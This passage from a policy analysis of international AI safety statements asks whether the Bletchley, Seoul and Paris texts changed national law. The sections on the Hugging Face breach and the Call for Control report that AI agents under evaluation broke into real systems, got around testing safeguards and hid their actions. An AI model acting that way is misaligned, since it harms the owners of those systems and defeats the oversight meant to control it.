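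Differences between national rules weaken some rules more than others. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever their developers are based, so a developer can't avoid it by moving abroad. Moving could, however, let a developer avoid a rule on how companies use models internally, such as California's. If a company in a permissive country publishes the weights of a dangerous model, strict rules elsewhere offer little protection.

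The other complaint is cost. Völkerrechtsblog argues that start-ups can't afford to comply with conflicting rules, which reduces competition. This is a fair point about everyday AI products, but it applies less to frontier rules, which mostly cover models that only very well-funded companies can train. Most frontier rules also differ without conflicting. For example, a company can report the same incident to both the EU and California. A conflict would arise if the US stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments while the European Commission demanded access to them.

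Differences between national approaches are useful where a harm is mainly local, or where nobody knows which remedy works. They are much harder to defend for risks such as AI helping someone build biological weapons, or humans losing control of AI, because weak rules in one country can expose all the others. For those risks, a common minimum would be better, with each country free to add to it. The Bletchley Declaration gives governments the same freedom to differ on both kinds of risk.

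### Interoperability

The governments that met in Seoul chose a compromise between common rules and separate ones. In their declaration, reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, leaders recognised "the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks". They did not define interoperability, but it generally means that countries keep their own rules and design them so that work done under one set is useful under another.

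The weakest form of coordination is for governments to use the same definitions, so that "loss of control" means the same thing in two reports. In a stronger form, they can accept one another's test results as evidence while applying their own thresholds. In the strongest, they can recognise one another's decisions, so that a model approved in one country needs no further approval in the next. Medicines regulators in the US and the EU use the middle form, relying on each other's factory inspections but deciding separately which drugs to approve.

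The Seoul texts mainly point towards the first two. Leaders said they would try to promote interoperability in "technical methodologies and overall approaches", and ministers aimed for it "across AI safety activity", mostly through partnerships between institutes, but neither group promised to accept another country's decisions. Ministers also said that tests had to take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, so they did not want one identical test everywhere.

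Suppose, for illustration, that a full evaluation of a model costs $2 million and five governments each require their own, for a total of $10 million. If they all accept one shared evaluation and each adds local tests for $200,000, the total falls to $3 million. The $7 million saved would matter little to a frontier developer. The bigger benefit is that four teams of scarce experts could work on something else, and a country without such a team could use the results.

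Governments can rely on a foreign test only if they know how it was done. The institutes' first joint exercise showed how much the procedure can change a score, but the US federal cyber tests are classified. Governments also compete over who writes the methods. *Who Governs the Machine?* cites work by Schmitt, who found that China, the EU and the US each try to shape international AI standards to suit their own interests.

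In October 2026, Vaishnaw urged the countries with the world's top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI, EconoTimes reported. A group that small could agree faster than a summit, but other countries would be using tests designed around the leaders' languages and concerns. The third joint exercise suggests an alternative, because Kenya wrote some of the fraud tasks and so helped decide what the test measured.

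## Whether the statements change national policy

A statement affects national policy only if the policy would have been different without it. The UK government expected the Bletchley summit to inform risk-based policies in participating countries. Some of those countries have since passed AI laws, but this alone does not show that the UK was right, because governments also legislate in response to accidents, elections and lobbying.

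### What would count as an effect

A statement's effect could show up as a national rule that cites it or copies its wording, a body that governments created because of it, or a promise that they kept on time. Each of these has to be compared with what would probably have happened without the statement. A copied phrase shows that lawmakers read the text, but they might have regulated the same thing in other words. A government may use a summit to announce a body it had already decided to set up, and ministers can easily meet a deadline if the work was nearly finished when they promised it.

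Counting laws does not solve this problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 8 of 28 signatories pass a frontier AI law within three years, compared with 6 of 28 similar countries that did not sign. The rates are 29% and 21%, but the standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. Even if half of the world's roughly 190 countries had signed and half had not, a difference of that size could still be chance. Governments that worry about AI are also more likely to sign in the first place. Tracing individual decisions is more informative.

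### The record since 2023

| Outcome | Statement | What would probably have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act repeats a phrase about misuse and control | Bletchley, 2023 | The EU would have regulated the same models in slightly different words |
| The International AI Safety Report | Bletchley, 2023 | The UK might have commissioned a report alone, without nominees from 29 countries |
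| A network of AI safety institutes, which first met six months later | Seoul, 2024 | Some institutes would have worked in pairs, as the UK and US had already agreed to do |
| Proposals for severe-risk thresholds by February 2025, which led to no agreed threshold | Seoul, 2024 | Much the same |
| Company safety frameworks by February 2025, with at most 12 of 20 on time | Seoul, 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit |
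| A UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI | Paris, 2025 | The same, since UN members had agreed to create both in September 2024 |

The International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes are the outcomes most likely to be real effects of the statements. Governments asked for something specific each time, got it fairly quickly, and would probably have ended up with something smaller without the statements. But both are joint technical work, and neither requires developers to do anything.

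Statements may also affect national rules indirectly, through companies. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires the kind of safety framework that companies had promised in Seoul. The idea was already in Californian politics, though. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required written safety protocols, and its sponsor introduced it three months before the Seoul summit. Seoul may have made SB 53 easier to pass, since it is hard for a company to object to a rule that it must do what it has already promised.

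Vietnam endorsed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul text but has an AI law, while the UK endorsed both and had no frontier AI law by the end of 2025. This suggests that signing does not make a large difference, because signatories would probably regulate frontier AI more than other countries if it did. But the comparison could miss an effect on signatories and non-signatories alike, since officials in non-signatory countries can read the statements too. It could also miss cases where an official used a statement to win an argument inside a ministry, which would leave little public trace.

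### Studies of compliance

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto produces the longest-running studies of whether governments keep summit promises. Its researchers select some of the commitments from each G7 summit and score what each member did before the next one, giving +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The scores show which governments did nothing, but they are much weaker evidence that a summit caused anything, because a government can score +1 for a policy it had planned for years. Vague promises also tend to score well. A government that promised only to "recognise the importance" of something could comply by holding a workshop.

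*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the US government. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%. The researchers relied on what companies had disclosed, so some of the low security scores may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Although these commitments were national, they overlap with the Seoul summit commitments on testing and security.

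Since February 2025, the OECD has run a reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima Process. Organisations that develop AI voluntarily answer a questionnaire based on the Hiroshima code of conduct. The questions cover how they identify and manage risks, what they publish, how they handle incidents, how they label AI-generated content and what safety research they fund. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several large Japanese companies. The OECD publishes the answers, so anyone can compare developers' practices.

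These are the organisations' own accounts, and most of the large developers had already published much of the same information elsewhere. The system partly fills the gap in reporting that the Bletchley signatories left, but it covers only companies and collects nothing from governments about their own policies, so it can't show whether a G7 member changed a law because of the Hiroshima Process.

### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach

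In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The incident gave governments a real case, which they had lacked at Bletchley, related to one of the two risks they had named.

The UN's scientific panel assessed the breach in its first thematic brief, released on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release about the brief, lists three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one the developer did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found that all three had occurred together in a real system.

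The panel gave two explanations that point towards different policies. The first is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. A government that accepted only this explanation would tighten rules on how developers isolate the systems they test. The second, which the panel called the "more insidious and grave concern", is that today's training methods can produce agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing. Better isolation would not fix that, so a government that took this concern seriously would have to look at how developers train agents.

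The experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not treat their uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable. They found that the governance challenge is moving from AI models to AI agents, which existing laws are poorly suited to handle. The thresholds in the EU, South Korea and California all depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, but an agent's danger also depends on which tools and networks it can reach.

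The panel produced the brief in about two months, which is fast for a UN body. But speed alone does not give the brief influence over policy, and the leaders who issued a statement on the same day did not mention it.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway led the Call for Control (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They attributed the wider warning to "leading scientists and executives". The incident probably prompted both the brief and the Call, so the Call is not good evidence that a shared scientific assessment leads to political action.

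The leaders' demand for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" is the strongest wording on testing in any of the statements so far. They addressed it to companies, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and none of the signatories committed to passing such a law.

They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Governments had failed to agree on any such thresholds after Seoul, so the proposed institution would first have to set some.

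The Finnish page listed 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counted 21 countries a day later. Another country may have joined, since the Call was open to more endorsements, or the higher figure may count Finland twice, because both its president and prime minister signed.

The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing from the signatories, according to Stanciuc. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. South Korea is not on the Finnish list either, so none of the four countries that hosted the main AI summits had signed on the first day. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large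 economies. The UK may therefore have wanted to avoid committing itself early, though this is a guess.

### The Security Council meeting

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to call a high-level meeting on 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the Council should take up the subject because AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get.

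Yoshua Bengio and three company heads addressed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out their proposals:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities.
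- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify commitments and for common tests for misuse and loss of control.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did. He also warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

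All four wanted better reporting of incidents. The Center on International Cooperation reports that, on the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. He had signed the Call for Control two days earlier, and an incident at home may have mattered more to him than any shared assessment.

Governments disagreed much more than the four speakers did. Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua article, that France's foreign minister wanted countries to write rules together within the UN. The British foreign secretary said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and that AI companies were transparent. Russia's delegate accepted that people must control AI, but said each state should choose its own controls. Russia's position is close to the "respective" policies of the Bletchley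 agenda, but without the shared work on risks.

The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had already taken this position in June, when an American official presented a rival text, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, and told governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

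China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called for technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. So China and the US were both missing from the Call for Control, but probably for different reasons, since China might support a UN text while the US objects to global governance in any forum.

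*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries announced a narrower agreement on 26 September, after a summit in Washington. They would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details. Still, institutions in these two countries produce most of the world's notable AI models, so a working channel between them could matter more than many other signatories.

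### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), about 50 people took part, including the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but the US did not sign. Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

Official versions of the Paris call differ in whom they list and slightly in wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states, ten companies and four civil society groups on 9 November. The next day, the Dutch government listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results,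 but the Canadian version does not. Canada's page describes the statement as "being updated", so the page may reproduce an earlier draft.

| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | Disclose capabilities and known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut models down |
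| Governments | Coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give all regions access to expertise | Help build a common evaluation framework, publish non-sensitive results, and offer channels for whistleblowers |
| UN | Members explore an institution for standards and verification | No request |
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September; 21 and the Commission by a count on 22 September | Six states and ten companies on Canada's page of 9 November; nine and nine on the Dutch page of 10 November |
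| Missing | US, China, UK, France, Japan and India | US, China, Google and Meta |

Companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, which they had not done at Bletchley. This partly makes up for the American absence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made promises that their own government did not. The Seoul ministers focused on released models, but developers in Paris committed to being able to shut models down "including during training and internal use". The signatories also named cyber attacks alongside weapons and loss of control.

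The signatories were more hesitant about incidents. They recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Seven weeks earlier, Altman and Amodei had asked the Security Council for considerably more, yet both their companies signed the weaker wording. The companies may have accepted it to keep some government's support.

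The signatories credited earlier work, including the Hiroshima Process, the companies' Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. They did not mention Bletchley, New Delhi or the UN panel. Judged by citations, the statements influence later ones, and those with specific promises seem the most useful.

### Whether the Paris Call lacks teeth

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French centre that works on preventing major AI risks, says the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. CeSIA had criticised the New Delhi declaration on similar grounds in a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

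The text supports this criticism. The signatories set no deadlines, no shared limits on risk and no penalties. They promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only with those that national authorities have established or recognised. In a country without such standards, a company would have nothing to comply with. Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices", which lets a company continue much as before.

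Some commitments in the Paris Call are specific enough for outsiders to check. Governments committed to offering secure and confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation. In a year, anyone can check whether Canada or the UK has such a channel. The promise is a weaker test of whether the Call changes policy in France, Finland and the Netherlands, because EU law already protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.

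Voluntary texts sometimes lead to binding ones, which is the usual defence of them. In 1989, for example, two UN bodies introduced a voluntary procedure under which a country could refuse imports of certain pesticides and industrial chemicals. Governments used it for nine years before adopting the Rotterdam Convention, which made the procedure binding. Governments also agreed non-binding principles on forests in 1992, but more than thirty years later there was still no global forest treaty.

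One difference is that the chemicals scheme gave officials a procedure to follow, so they knew what worked by the time they negotiated the treaty, whereas the forest principles gave them very little to put into practice. If that explains the outcomes, the repository and the incident alerts in the Paris Call are better foundations for a treaty than its general principles, provided governments build them.

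Voluntary texts can also take the place of binding rules. In September, company executives whom Trump had convened signed an agreement that relies mostly on industry self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A government that doesn't want to legislate can point to such an agreement as evidence that it has acted.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

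On 16 September, António Guterres said that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

On 23 November, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN secretary-general urged UN members to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set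 up guardrails for AI* (2026). He added that the companies that build the systems had to be held accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

The Barbados summit issued its own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Although its title refers to safety, it urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips and urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Developing countries had also made capacity their priority in Geneva in July. They would probably be reluctant to support a global framework that didn't address it.

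A year is very little time, given that the Council of Europe's treaty took more than two years to negotiate among far fewer countries. A non-binding framework could go faster. Guterres also leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor would have to take up the deadline. The second UN Dialogue, in May 2027, is the obvious place to start because its co-chairs already have to seek common understandings. American opposition to global governance is a bigger obstacle than the short deadline. UN members could adopt a framework over an American objection, as they did when they appointed the scientific panel, but most of the leading developers would then be under the jurisdiction of a government that had rejected it.

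### National measures since the breach

The Paris Call was less than a month old in early December 2026, so it was too soon to expect it to have led to a law. More time had passed since the July breach, and some governments had begun to respond to AI incidents.

California acted fastest, with Newsom's order in September and the bills in December. The state is not a party to any of the statements. SB 53 did not cover the breach, and that gave the state's politicians enough reason to act without an international statement.

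India also came to support the idea of an AI law in these months, but it was not on the list for the Call for Control. Its officials cited the technology and American policy as reasons.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents have renewed calls in the EU for a law on who pays when AI causes harm. The EU had withdrawn an earlier proposal, the AI Liability Directive. In the Paris Call, policymakers recognised that legal frameworks need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. If the Commission proposes a new liability law, France, Finland and the Netherlands could cite that sentence to support it. But members of the European Parliament were already arguing for such a law in October, before anyone had signed the Paris Call, so it would be hard to give the Call much of the credit.
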